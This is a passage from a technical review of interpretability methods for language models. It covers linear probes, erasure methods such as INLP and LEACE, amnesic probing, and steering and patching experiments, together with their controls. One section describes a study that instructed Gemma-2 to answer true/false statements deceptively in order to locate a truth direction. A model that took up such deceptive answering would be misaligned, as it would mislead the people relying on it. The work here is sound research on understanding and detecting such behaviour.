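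The regularized probe also had an advantage because Emneby and colleagues chose its penalty from about a dozen candidates by their intervention loss. But they trained each candidate probe only to predict birth years, so it is still informative that one ended up so close to the intervention-trained direction. High variance alone does not explain this closeness, because the regularized probe puts little weight on the highest-variance principal direction, which has about 6,700 times the variance of the probe's own direction. In Llama, very large penalties also made interventions less effective.

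Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by its effect in interventions. This is sensible for a probe meant for steering, provided that researchers test the chosen probe on new examples. Researchers who already know which directions affect the output can also restrict the probe to them. For a probe that only has to detect something, held-out accuracy is the better criterion. The paper's theory covers regression on continuous targets, while most probes are classifiers, and its experiments on full-sized language models cover only one model and one property.

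### Comparing directions at the same side effect

An earlier benchmark, *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), found that directions can detect a concept equally well but steer very differently. It compared methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models. Linear probes and mean differences were almost equally good at detection, with average AUROCs of 0.940 and 0.942. For steering, another language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. Probes had an average overall score of 0.098 and mean differences 0.239. Wu and colleagues chose the best steering strength for each method and concept, so the probes did not score lower just because the steering was too weak. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better than either method, scoring 0.894.

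The benchmark also tested sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features out of many thousands, each with its own direction. Choosing the feature for a concept by how well it detected that concept in the training texts, rather than by its existing description, raised the average AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

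The directions that Sadeghi and Becker compared run from the discriminant to the mean difference:

w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, scaled to length 1

where I is the identity matrix, so that λ is added to the variance in every direction. A small λ gives a direction close to the discriminant, and a large one gives the mean difference. They express λ as a multiple of τ, the average variance per dimension within a class. Because they had fewer examples than dimensions, Σ has no inverse, and the directions with the smallest λ only approximate a true discriminant.

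All the directions were compared at the same level of side effect, measured as the average change in the model's next-token predictions on 200 unrelated sentences, so that no direction gained an advantage by disturbing the model more. The tests covered truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

In all six combinations, probes worked best near λ = τ, where their AUROC on held-out examples was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best between λ = 10τ and λ = 316τ. The table shows how strongly three of the directions steered, with the mean difference's effect set to 1.

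| Concept | Model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

Geometry accounts for much of this. The directions near λ = τ have a cosine similarity of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference. For the same side effect, researchers can push about 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along them as along the mean difference, which does not make up for the poor alignment. Sadeghi and Becker calculated how strongly each direction would steer if only the part of the push along the mean difference mattered. Across the range of directions, the calculated effects correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00. The calculation underestimated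 the effects for Gemma and for some of the sentiment results, so other parts of the push can also contribute.

They then repeated the comparison at ten layers of each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were, though the two ranges partly overlapped in four of the 59. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer the model at all. The 60 combinations are far from independent, but the pattern is very consistent.

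Which direction steers best is less clear. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had 27 to 56 percent more effect on new data than the mean difference did. But the probes used up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompts used only the first 24 words, plus the phrase "Overall, the experience was". When Sadeghi and Becker used the same short text for both, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31 percent in Qwen. The best steering directions were still closer to the mean difference than the best probes were.

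The gap between probing and steering also depends on the concept. For a third concept, whether the model can reach a correct answer to a factual question, the best probe was almost as effective as the mean difference at making the models say they did not know. On questions where the models gave inconsistent wrong answers, the probe had 73 to 100 percent of the mean difference's effect.

### Which parts of a truth direction affect the answers

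When a direction affects a model's output, only some of its parts may contribute to that effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to divide a truth direction from earlier work into features. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively, and studied the activations at layer 20. The direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

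One study rejected logistic regression for its analysis because the probe's weights depended too much on the regularization penalty. Accuracy on the training data stayed between 98 and 100 percent at every penalty strength tested. But of the 30 features with the largest weights in the unregularized probe, only about 4 were still in the top 30 under the strongest penalty. Many different planes separated the data, so there was no single answer to which features the probe relied on.

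The truth direction that Tiwari and colleagues chose comes from regressing the activations on whether each statement is true and whether it contains a negation, with no regularization penalty to set. The regression predicts activations from labels, so the direction is a pattern rather than a filter, and is closer to a mean difference than to a discriminant.

The autoencoder's 16,384 features were ranked in two ways. The first ranking used |w·d|, where w is the truth direction and d is the feature's direction, to measure how strongly the feature would affect the probe's score. The second used the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" to estimate how strongly the feature would affect the model's answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

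They then removed sets of features from the activations and counted how many answers changed. Removing features near the top of both rankings changed 13 percent of answers with 16 features and 27 percent with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6 percent, and removing random features changed 1 percent. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller. Removing the shared features changed 12.2 percent of answers, compared with 8.5 percent for the probe-only features and 1.0 percent for random ones.

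A further comparison suggests that the problem lies in the ranking by |w·d|, not in the probe. A feature's contribution to the probe's score is f·(w·d), where f is how active the feature is, but |w·d| ignores f. Tiwari and colleagues therefore also selected features by their contribution to the score. The table compares results for sets of 16 features, averaged over five random samples of statements.

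| Features removed | Answers changed (%) | Change in the probe's score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's score | 17.6 | 39.9 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1 | 4.9 |
| Highest by \|w·d\| | 6.1 | 16.4 |
| Highest by gradient | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The features that contributed most to the probe's score also changed the most answers, nearly three times as many as the features with the highest |w·d|. This agrees with the distinction between filters and patterns. A weight shows how the score would respond if a feature changed, but researchers also need to know how the feature behaves in the data to learn what the score depends on.

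Removing the entire truth direction changed 18.1 percent of answers, so the direction affects the output, but its role is less certain. In one test with 800 statements, removing the 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so most changes would be expected to go in that direction. Even so, 12 percent of the "True" answers changed, compared with 4 percent of the "False" ones, and the share of correct answers fell from 40 to 33 percent. The shared features seem to push the model toward answering "True", but this does not establish that the model uses them to judge whether a statement is true.

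## Testing use by removing the separable information

If a model uses a piece of information, erasing that information from its activations should change the model's behavior. The reliability of this test depends on the quality of the erasure, and erasing one property without disturbing anything else is hard.

### Erasers and their guarantees

The simplest eraser removes the activation's component along one direction. If v is a vector of length 1, the erased activation is

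h − (h·v)v

Every erased activation has a component of zero along v. If v is a probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, that probe now gives every example the same score, b. A new probe may still be able to predict the label from other directions.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the step. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier, projects out its weights, trains a new classifier on what remains, and continues until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common class. They used it to remove gender associations from word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100 to 49.3 percent, but a small neural network still reached 85 percent.

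*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repetition with a formula. It proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when all classes have the same average activation. (Logistic regression's loss is convex.) For a yes/no label, let μ be the average activation, Σ the covariance matrix of all activations, and σ the vector of covariances between each entry and the label. The eraser is

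r(h) = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·σ)] σ, with w = Σ⁻¹σ

In Haufe and colleagues' terms, w is a filter and σ is its pattern. LEACE estimates the label with the best linear filter and subtracts that estimate from the activations along the pattern. LEACE changes the activations less, in mean squared distance, than any other affine map that makes the class averages equal.

Mean projection is simpler. For two classes, it is the one-direction eraser with v along the difference between the class means, and it also makes those means equal. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one such projection removed information about a label about as well as many rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the word vectors less.

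The earlier noise-canceling example, with h₁ = y + n and h₂ = n, shows how the erasers differ:

| Eraser | Erased activation | Best accuracy on y afterward | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projecting out the probe (1, −1) | (n + y/2, n + y/2) | 69% | 0.5 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 50% | 3 |
| Mean projection | (0, n) | 50% | 2 |
| LEACE | (n, n) | 50% | 1 |

INLP also destroys n, which the model may need for something else.

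LEACE's guarantee covers only linear predictors, but a model's later layers are nonlinear. The guarantee also applies only to the dataset as a whole, so gender could be undecodable across all professions and still decodable among nurses. Ravfogel and colleagues point out this problem for linear erasure in general. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that a linear score can have an AUROC other than 0.5 even when the classes have equal averages.

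### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to find out which properties BERT uses to predict words. They erased six properties from its last layer, one at a time. The input included the word to be predicted, so accuracy was 94 percent before any erasure. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions as INLP had.

| Property | Probe accuracy (majority class) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
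|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes found phrase boundaries easily, but erasing them did not lower word accuracy. The probe for grammatical relations was the least accurate, yet erasing those relations lowered word accuracy the most. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and word accuracy after erasure was about 0.09. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, since only a value near 0.89 would have been significant. The phrase boundary result is better evidence that a high probe score does not imply use, at least at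 this layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the word from BERT, erasing the boundaries lowered accuracy by half a point to one point more than random removal did.

The large effects are harder to interpret. INLP removed 738 of 768 dimensions to erase grammatical relations, and removing the same number of random dimensions did nearly as much damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties. In each cell, the number before the slash is word accuracy after erasure, and the number after it is word accuracy with an equal number of random directions removed.

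| Eraser | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than random removal, so those results are not evidence that the model uses those properties. Erasing grammatical relations with LEACE reduced performance by about 7 points, compared with 85 for INLP, so most of the INLP effect probably came from the number of dimensions removed.

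The kinds of errors BERT made are more convincing. With the word hidden, erasing coarse part-of-speech information reduced accuracy on conjunctions from 78 to 4 percent, but on nouns only from 43 to 34 percent. BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". We would expect BERT to replace function words with nouns and verbs this often if it had lost part-of-speech information, but not if the damage were general.

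*LEACE* also describes erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of seven larger language models. In LLaMA-7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. In three of the four Pythia models, however, the loss rose above 2.66 bits, which is what predicting from token frequencies alone would give. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should do better than that, so some of the increase probably came from other damage.

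### Completeness and selectivity

A good erasure is complete, removing all of the property, and selective, removing nothing else. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is a different measure.) Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both in BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The verb has to agree with "boy", so they changed or erased the subject's grammatical number in BERT's representation and checked whether the other noun's number stayed the same.

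They measured this with validation probes, which they trained on separate sentences where the two numbers were uncorrelated. If a validation probe gives the subject a probability p of being singular after erasure, then

completeness = 1 − 2|p − ½|

When the aim is to remove the information about number, completeness is 1 if the probe is undecided between singular and plural and 0 if it is certain. When the aim is to change singular to plural, completeness is the probability the probe assigns to plural. Selectivity is 1 minus the change in the probe's probabilities for the other noun, as a fraction of the largest possible change.

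At its best setting in the last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep, which uses the same kind of classifiers to push activations to the other side of the boundary, scored 1.00 and 0.72. A method that changes activations along the gradient of a nonlinear probe scored 0.89 and 0.40. Stronger interventions generally raised completeness until selectivity began to fall, and no method was reliable at every layer. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to Llama-3-8B.

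INLP's low completeness may partly result from how completeness is measured. A sentence's subject is either singular or plural, so the validation probes were never trained on activations that lack grammatical number. Canby and colleagues think this is probably why erasers score worse than methods that swap one value for another. The model's later layers have never received such activations either, so a change in behavior after erasure may come from the unfamiliar input.

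### Why a probe can erase the wrong features

An eraser built from a probe removes whatever the probe relies on. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, by Kumar, Tan and Sharma, proves that this can include features unrelated to the concept, even when the concept's own feature is enough for perfect accuracy. The proof concerns probes that maximize the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples.

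An example with four activations shows the problem. Let the first entry carry the concept and the second a feature that the model needs for its task. The concept is present in (1, 1) and (3, −1), and absent in (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first entry alone separates the two classes with a margin of 1. The direction w = (1, 1) separates them with a margin of 1.41, because the task feature happens to agree with the concept in (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the two examples nearest the boundary when only the first entry is used. A margin-maximizing probe therefore gives the two entries equal weight.

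Projecting out this probe's direction turns both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0). A model that answers with the sign of the second entry never uses the concept, but after the projection it can no longer answer in half the cases. A researcher would wrongly conclude from this failure that the model had used the concept.

Kumar and colleagues tested this with classifiers they had trained not to use a concept. When the concept was correlated with the task, INLP eventually reduced accuracy to chance on a dataset of sentence pairs and below 60 percent on two sets of tweets. They recommend testing any erasure method on such classifiers, since a good method should not reduce their accuracy.

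Mean projection and LEACE both leave the second entry intact in the four-point example, because its average is the same with and without the concept. If the second entry were correlated with the concept across the dataset, the mean difference would include it and both methods would remove some of it. Researchers therefore need balanced data for erasure as much as for probing.

### If behavior changes

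If performance drops after erasure, the model may have used the erased information, or the erasure may have damaged another computation that shares the same directions. Removing random directions as a control helps distinguish these explanations. Activations often vary more along the difference between class means than along a random direction, so removing the class-mean direction changes them more. The control should therefore match the size of the change as well as the number of directions removed.

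*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports that projecting out one direction at all 80 layers of a model reduced the number of responses that "derailed" from 21 to 9 of 50 in one test and from 23 to 5 in another. Projecting out a random direction, as a control, left the counts at 19 and 23. It still changed the wording of more than 80 percent of the responses, which is a useful check that the control affected the model's output.

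Even comparison with a well-matched random direction cannot rule out that the erasure damaged a particular overlapping feature. To check for such damage, researchers have to measure other properties and abilities after the erasure, as Canby and colleagues did with the second noun. Elazar and colleagues instead tried to restore the erased property by appending the correct labels to the activations and retraining the word-prediction layer. Accuracy recovered for every property except grammatical relations. But this control is easy to pass, because a retrained layer can use the labels to make up for other losses.

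Plain projection can also do damage by setting the position along v to zero. If normal activations all lie near 50 on that axis, zero is far from any value the later layers normally receive. Setting the position to its average, as LEACE does, avoids this.

### If behavior does not change

If performance doesn't drop, the model may not use the information, it may use another copy, or later layers may make up for the loss. To look for a copy, researchers can train a new probe on the erased activations. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) did this after removing single directions, and the new probe regained the original accuracy in every case. When Jiang used INLP instead and compared the effect with that of removing random subspaces of equal dimension, representations that had looked causally inert turned out to account for most of the task performance. INLP can also damage unrelated features,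 so this reversal is not conclusive, but the original null results were clearly not evidence that the model didn't use the information.

Repeated projection does not always remove every copy of the information either. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a label for correctness was still decodable after 32 rounds of INLP, with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.75 in five models. RLACE, which searches for the projection that most impairs a linear classifier, reduced the AUROC to about 0.5. The paper calls the removed direction necessary, but only for detecting correctness, not for the model's behavior.

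A probe's failure at the edited layer does not rule out recovery of the information in later layers. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) describes using LEACE to erase how spread out a galaxy looks from an early layer of a network that processes telescope data. A new probe's R² fell from 0.903 to zero, but returned to 0.909 after the next attention step. An eraser fitted to shuffled labels had almost no effect. The researchers had fitted the eraser to averages over all tokens, so individual tokens could still hold the information. They could not tell whether the network recomputed the erased representation or formed a different one. Elazar and colleagues also found that after erasure in one of BERT's first seven layers, probes at later layers recovered most of their accuracy.

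Researchers can test for such recovery by erasing the property again at every later layer, fitting each eraser to the activations that the previous erasures produce. If new probes then stay at chance at every layer tested and behavior still does not change, the model probably does not use the property in a linearly decodable form.

Later layers can also compensate without restoring the information. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how, after one attention layer's output was removed, another layer made up for part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same across several model families, though the compensation was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts.

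*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the compensating parts do not switch on in response to damage. In four models that judged statements true or false, one or two neurons accounted for over half of the preference for the correct answer. Ahmad and colleagues weakened this signal in steps and measured the contributions of 81 later directions. Of these, 68 changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of the 68 worked against it. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, so the net change in behavior understates what the signal contributed. Researchers can detect either kind of compensation by holding the later components at their original values while erasing the signal. If behavior changes only when those components are held fixed, the later layers had been compensating.

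Interpreting a null result also requires evidence that an edit at that place could have had an effect. *Knocked Off Course* (2026), a study of robot controllers, includes a positive control for this. It erases the direction for an unexpected rotation, and it also steers along a direction for the target's position to test whether any edit at that token changes how the robot turns.

### Directions that steer but do not erase

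Suppose a model outputs the sign of h₁ + h₂ + h₃, and all three entries equal y. Erasing h₁ leaves 2y, so no answer changes. But if y is 1, subtracting 4 from h₁ makes the sum −1 and reverses the answer. Steering h₁ in this way can outweigh the copies in h₂ and h₃, which erasing h₁ leaves intact. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to prefer steering for studying how a model represents its personas, since other features may carry the same information and the model can derive it again from other tokens.

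In this example, mean projection would have removed all three copies, because the mean difference includes them all. It would not remove copies at other token positions, which attention can bring in later.

A direction may also steer the model even if the model's activations hardly vary along it in ordinary runs. Erasing the direction then changes nothing because there is almost no variation to remove, and the null result correctly indicates that the model does not normally rely on it.

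Redundancy can also make steering fail. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found that successive probes could still decode an object's direction of motion after earlier probe directions had been removed, and that steering worked only when it changed dozens of these probe directions together.

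## Testing use by steering and patching activations

Unlike erasure, which deletes a piece of information, steering and patching change its value, so a researcher can predict which way the output should move as well as whether it should move. If a model uses a sentiment direction to rate reviews, pushing a negative review's activation toward the positive side should make the model rate the review more positively.

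### The two procedures

To steer, a researcher chooses a layer, a vector v and a strength α, and replaces each activation h at that layer with

h̃ = h + αv

The vector is usually a mean difference or a probe's weights, often scaled to length 1 so that α alone sets the size of the push. A negative α pushes the other way. Activations differ in length from layer to layer, so *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) adds α‖h‖v instead. With the paper's usual α of 0.12, the push is 12 percent as long as the activation at every layer.

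Patching takes the new value from another run. Suppose that run A has the input "The Eiffel Tower is in" and run B has "The Colosseum is in". The researcher copies an activation from run A into run B at the same layer and lets run B continue. If the model then answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the copied activation matters for the answer. To patch a single direction v of length 1, the researcher computes each run's position along it, p_A = v·h_A and p_B = v·h_B, and replaces run B's activation with

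h̃_B = h_B + (p_A − p_B)v

The new activation has run A's position along v and is otherwise unchanged. This is steering with strength α = p_A − p_B, which varies between pairs of runs. Patching can therefore move the activation only as far as the two runs differ along v, whereas steering can use any α. If steering along a direction has a strong effect but patching along it has almost none, the model's activations probably vary too little along that direction to affect ordinary runs.

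### Controls for a steering test

A large enough push in almost any direction will change a model's output. Six controls help to rule out uninteresting explanations:

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Random directions of equal length | Any push of that size would have done the same |
| Equal side effects on unrelated text | The direction only disturbs the model more than its rivals do |
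| A check that the output is still coherent | The score rose because the model's text broke down |
| A dose-response curve over many strengths | The effect is an accident of one setting |
| A direction known to work | The procedure could not have detected an effect |
| An equivalence test | A "null" result only reflects too few trials |

Wang and colleagues used random directions as controls throughout their study of emotion in models that accept text, audio and images. They steered Qwen2.5-Omni-7B toward joy at four layers and scored its text with a separate classifier. Steering raised the classifier's average probability of joy by 0.549, while random directions of equal size lowered it by 0.098. In the study of reasoning modes described earlier, however, five of 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one.

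Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, however, because most directions have little effect on anything. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured how sensitive a model's output is to a push along vectors of equal length. Compared with random vectors, the output was 90 percent more sensitive to mean differences and 38 percent more sensitive to probe weights. A direction may therefore beat random ones only because it affects the output more in general. Sadeghi and Becker's method addresses this problem by comparing directions at equal side effects.

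Researchers should also measure how steering affects related concepts. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to rate the emotions in short stories. Steering toward sadness also raised its ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Across pairs of emotions, the size of this spillover correlated at 0.65 with how close the two emotions were in the model's ordinary ratings. Measuring only sadness would have made the direction look more specific to sadness than it is.

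To check for coherence, Wang and colleagues measured perplexity on ordinary text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. Steering toward joy raised it from 5.62 to 8.39, an increase of almost half, which they describe as moderate. Accuracy on mathematical word problems rose from 16 to 18 percent, but this is weak evidence that reasoning was unharmed because accuracy was so low to begin with. Shafran and Geva instead combine the scores for concept and fluency in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low. A text that scores 1 for the concept and 0.1 for fluency gets 0.18 overall. They also try 14 steering strengths, choosing the best on one set of prompts and scoring it on another.

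A dose-response curve should rise with α until the text breaks down, and a negative α should reverse the effect. But a smooth curve does not show that the effect is specific. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with information about choices such as the largest or smallest item in a list. The log-probability of the intended answer rose steadily with steering strength, by up to 0.222. However, the model's preferred answers did not change, and control interventions that shared the answer but not the computation had about the same effect.

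As a positive control, Quirke used a direction known to work, a function vector, which researchers build from a model's activations on worked examples of a task. Adding it should make the model do the task without examples. The vector raised the success rate from 26.7 to 80.0 percent when the prompt left the task open, but the rate stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. This shows that the steering procedure can supply a missing instruction, but not that it can override an existing one. The refusal direction, discussed later, can also serve as a positive control.

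An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. Quirke gave the same model problems such as (a + b) × c and (a − b) × c. The choice between plus and minus was easy to decode, but pushing activations along the decoded direction produced the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials. The 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate extended to 10.9 percent, which excluded the 30 percent effect Quirke had decided in advance to look for. With no successes in only ten trials, the interval would have extended to 31 percent and the result would have been inconclusive.

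Quirke also required the push to change the output measurably, since a push too weak to have any effect will always produce a null result. The push easily met this requirement in one direction between plus and minus but had almost no effect in the other, so the null result in the second direction is weaker evidence. There was also no positive control at the same layer.

### How patching can activate a dormant pathway

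A direction can pass all six controls even if the model does not use it in ordinary runs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a tiny network. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values h = (x, 0, x), and outputs

0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The input x reaches the output through h₃. Another copy of x, h₁, has no effect on the output. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is always zero. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ *disconnected* and h₂ *dormant*.

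Suppose a researcher patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that does not involve h₃. The runs' positions along v are 5/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0). The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched h₃.

Patching h₁ alone has no effect because the output ignores it, and patching h₂ alone has no effect because it is zero in both runs. Patching along a direction that combines them does have an effect, because it carries the difference in h₁ between the runs into h₂, which influences the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. A probe can run into the same problem because a disconnected entry like h₁ can separate two classes perfectly. If the probe's direction also overlaps with a dormant one, patching along it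 may seem to confirm that the model uses what the probe found.

They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The task is to complete sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the correct answer is "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that attention in layers 7 and 8 writes a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and that attention in layers 9 to 11 uses this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two steps and contributes almost nothing to the task.

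Makelov and colleagues searched that MLP's hidden values for the direction v along which patching most changed the model's preference between the names. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and repeated the search in the residual stream after layer 8. They also split each direction into a part that affects the output of the next weights and a part that doesn't. The MLP has 3,072 hidden values but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so changes along at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions have no effect on its output.

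In the table, a reduction of 100 percent means that the average preference for the correct name disappeared, and a larger reduction means that it reversed.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference (%) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8 | 0.0 |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Readable part of that direction | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
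| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Readable part of that direction | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name, but patching one direction in it removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared when only the readable part of that direction was patched, as expected if the runs differ mainly in the ignored part. By contrast, patching the readable part of the direction in the residual stream had nearly as much effect as patching the whole direction, which agrees with what earlier researchers had found about the task.

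Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the inventors of the search method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such results as facts about how networks spread information over many entries. Their main argument is that even the tiny network's genuine direction, h₃, fails the test. The output depends only on the position along (0, 2, 1), so the readable part of (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20 percent of the full effect.

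This calculation omits a step, because Makelov and colleagues scale the readable part to length 1 before patching along the subspace it spans. With scaling, the patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8), the output is 5, and h₃ passes. Scaling removes the shortfall, whereas Wu and colleagues expect it to make the shortfall larger. The test still cannot distinguish h₃ from the misleading direction in this network, because the readable parts of both lie along (0, 2, 1) and both pass. Without scaling, the misleading direction does better than h₃, keeping 40 percent of its effect.

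Both groups also recognize that the labels in the tiny network are partly arbitrary, because after a suitable rotation of the hidden values, the misleading direction plays the role of h₃. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's hidden values with the residual stream, which is a separate part of the model.

Wu and colleagues' second objection is that the MLP direction changed only 4.2 percent of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that a drop in the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50 percent without changing any behavior. This is true, but GPT-2's average preference for the correct name was much stronger, at odds of about 33 to 1. By the same measure, a reduction of 46.7 percent would leave odds of roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues anticipate the objection, arguing that several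 components contribute to the answer, so one component can matter without reversing the answer alone.

A third objection concerns a similar experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. Wu and colleagues are right that such a direction may only make the model return one particular answer.

The comparison with patching the whole layer is the strongest evidence in the dispute, and it doesn't depend on splitting v. If patching one direction has a much larger effect than patching the entire component that contains it, the patch has either activated a dormant pathway or separated two effects that normally cancel. In both cases, the component as a whole doesn't pass the information on in ordinary runs. Researchers should always report this comparison, since it needs only one extra patch.

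### Steered states that no prompt produces

Steering can also take a model into states that no input would produce. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that this almost always happens. A model has countably many possible prompts, so its natural activations form a countable set of points in a space with thousands of dimensions. If we add a random vector to one of these points, the probability of landing exactly on another is zero.

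A mean difference is computed from the model's own activations, so it is not random. Mishra and colleagues therefore treat the distance between a steered state and a natural one as a function of the model's weights. For the usual smooth kinds of network, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give a nonzero distance, which completes the proof. They also show that if someone chooses a vector to force a match at one token, the states almost surely differ again at the next.

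The test used three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every possible token at each position. The algorithm recovered all the original prompts from natural activations. With steered activations, it found no match even for the first token. The closest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, so the model behaved as it would without steering.

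The theorem concerns only exact matches, which limits its relevance to steering experiments. Adding a vector a billionth as long as the activation would also produce a state that matches no prompt, but the model's output would hardly change. It matters more whether the steered state is far enough from natural ones for later layers to process it differently, and Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. Their proof also does not cover quantization, which rounds a model's numbers to save memory, though a test on one quantized model gave similar results. Still, they reasonably warn that a large effect from steering may come from a computation that the model never performs on real text.

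### Restored activations that do not transfer

Patching uses values from real runs, but it can also support claims that are too strong. Quirke studied attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct added and subtracted clock times. Removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of problem. Restoring the original activation of the most important of these heads at the prompt's tokens repaired 82 percent of the damage. A probe could also decode which kind of computation the prompt required.

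To test whether this head controls whether the model adds or subtracts, Quirke moved the head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the answer to the addition problem by 1.209, but an activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The head's activation therefore had a broad effect on the answers that was not specific to addition.

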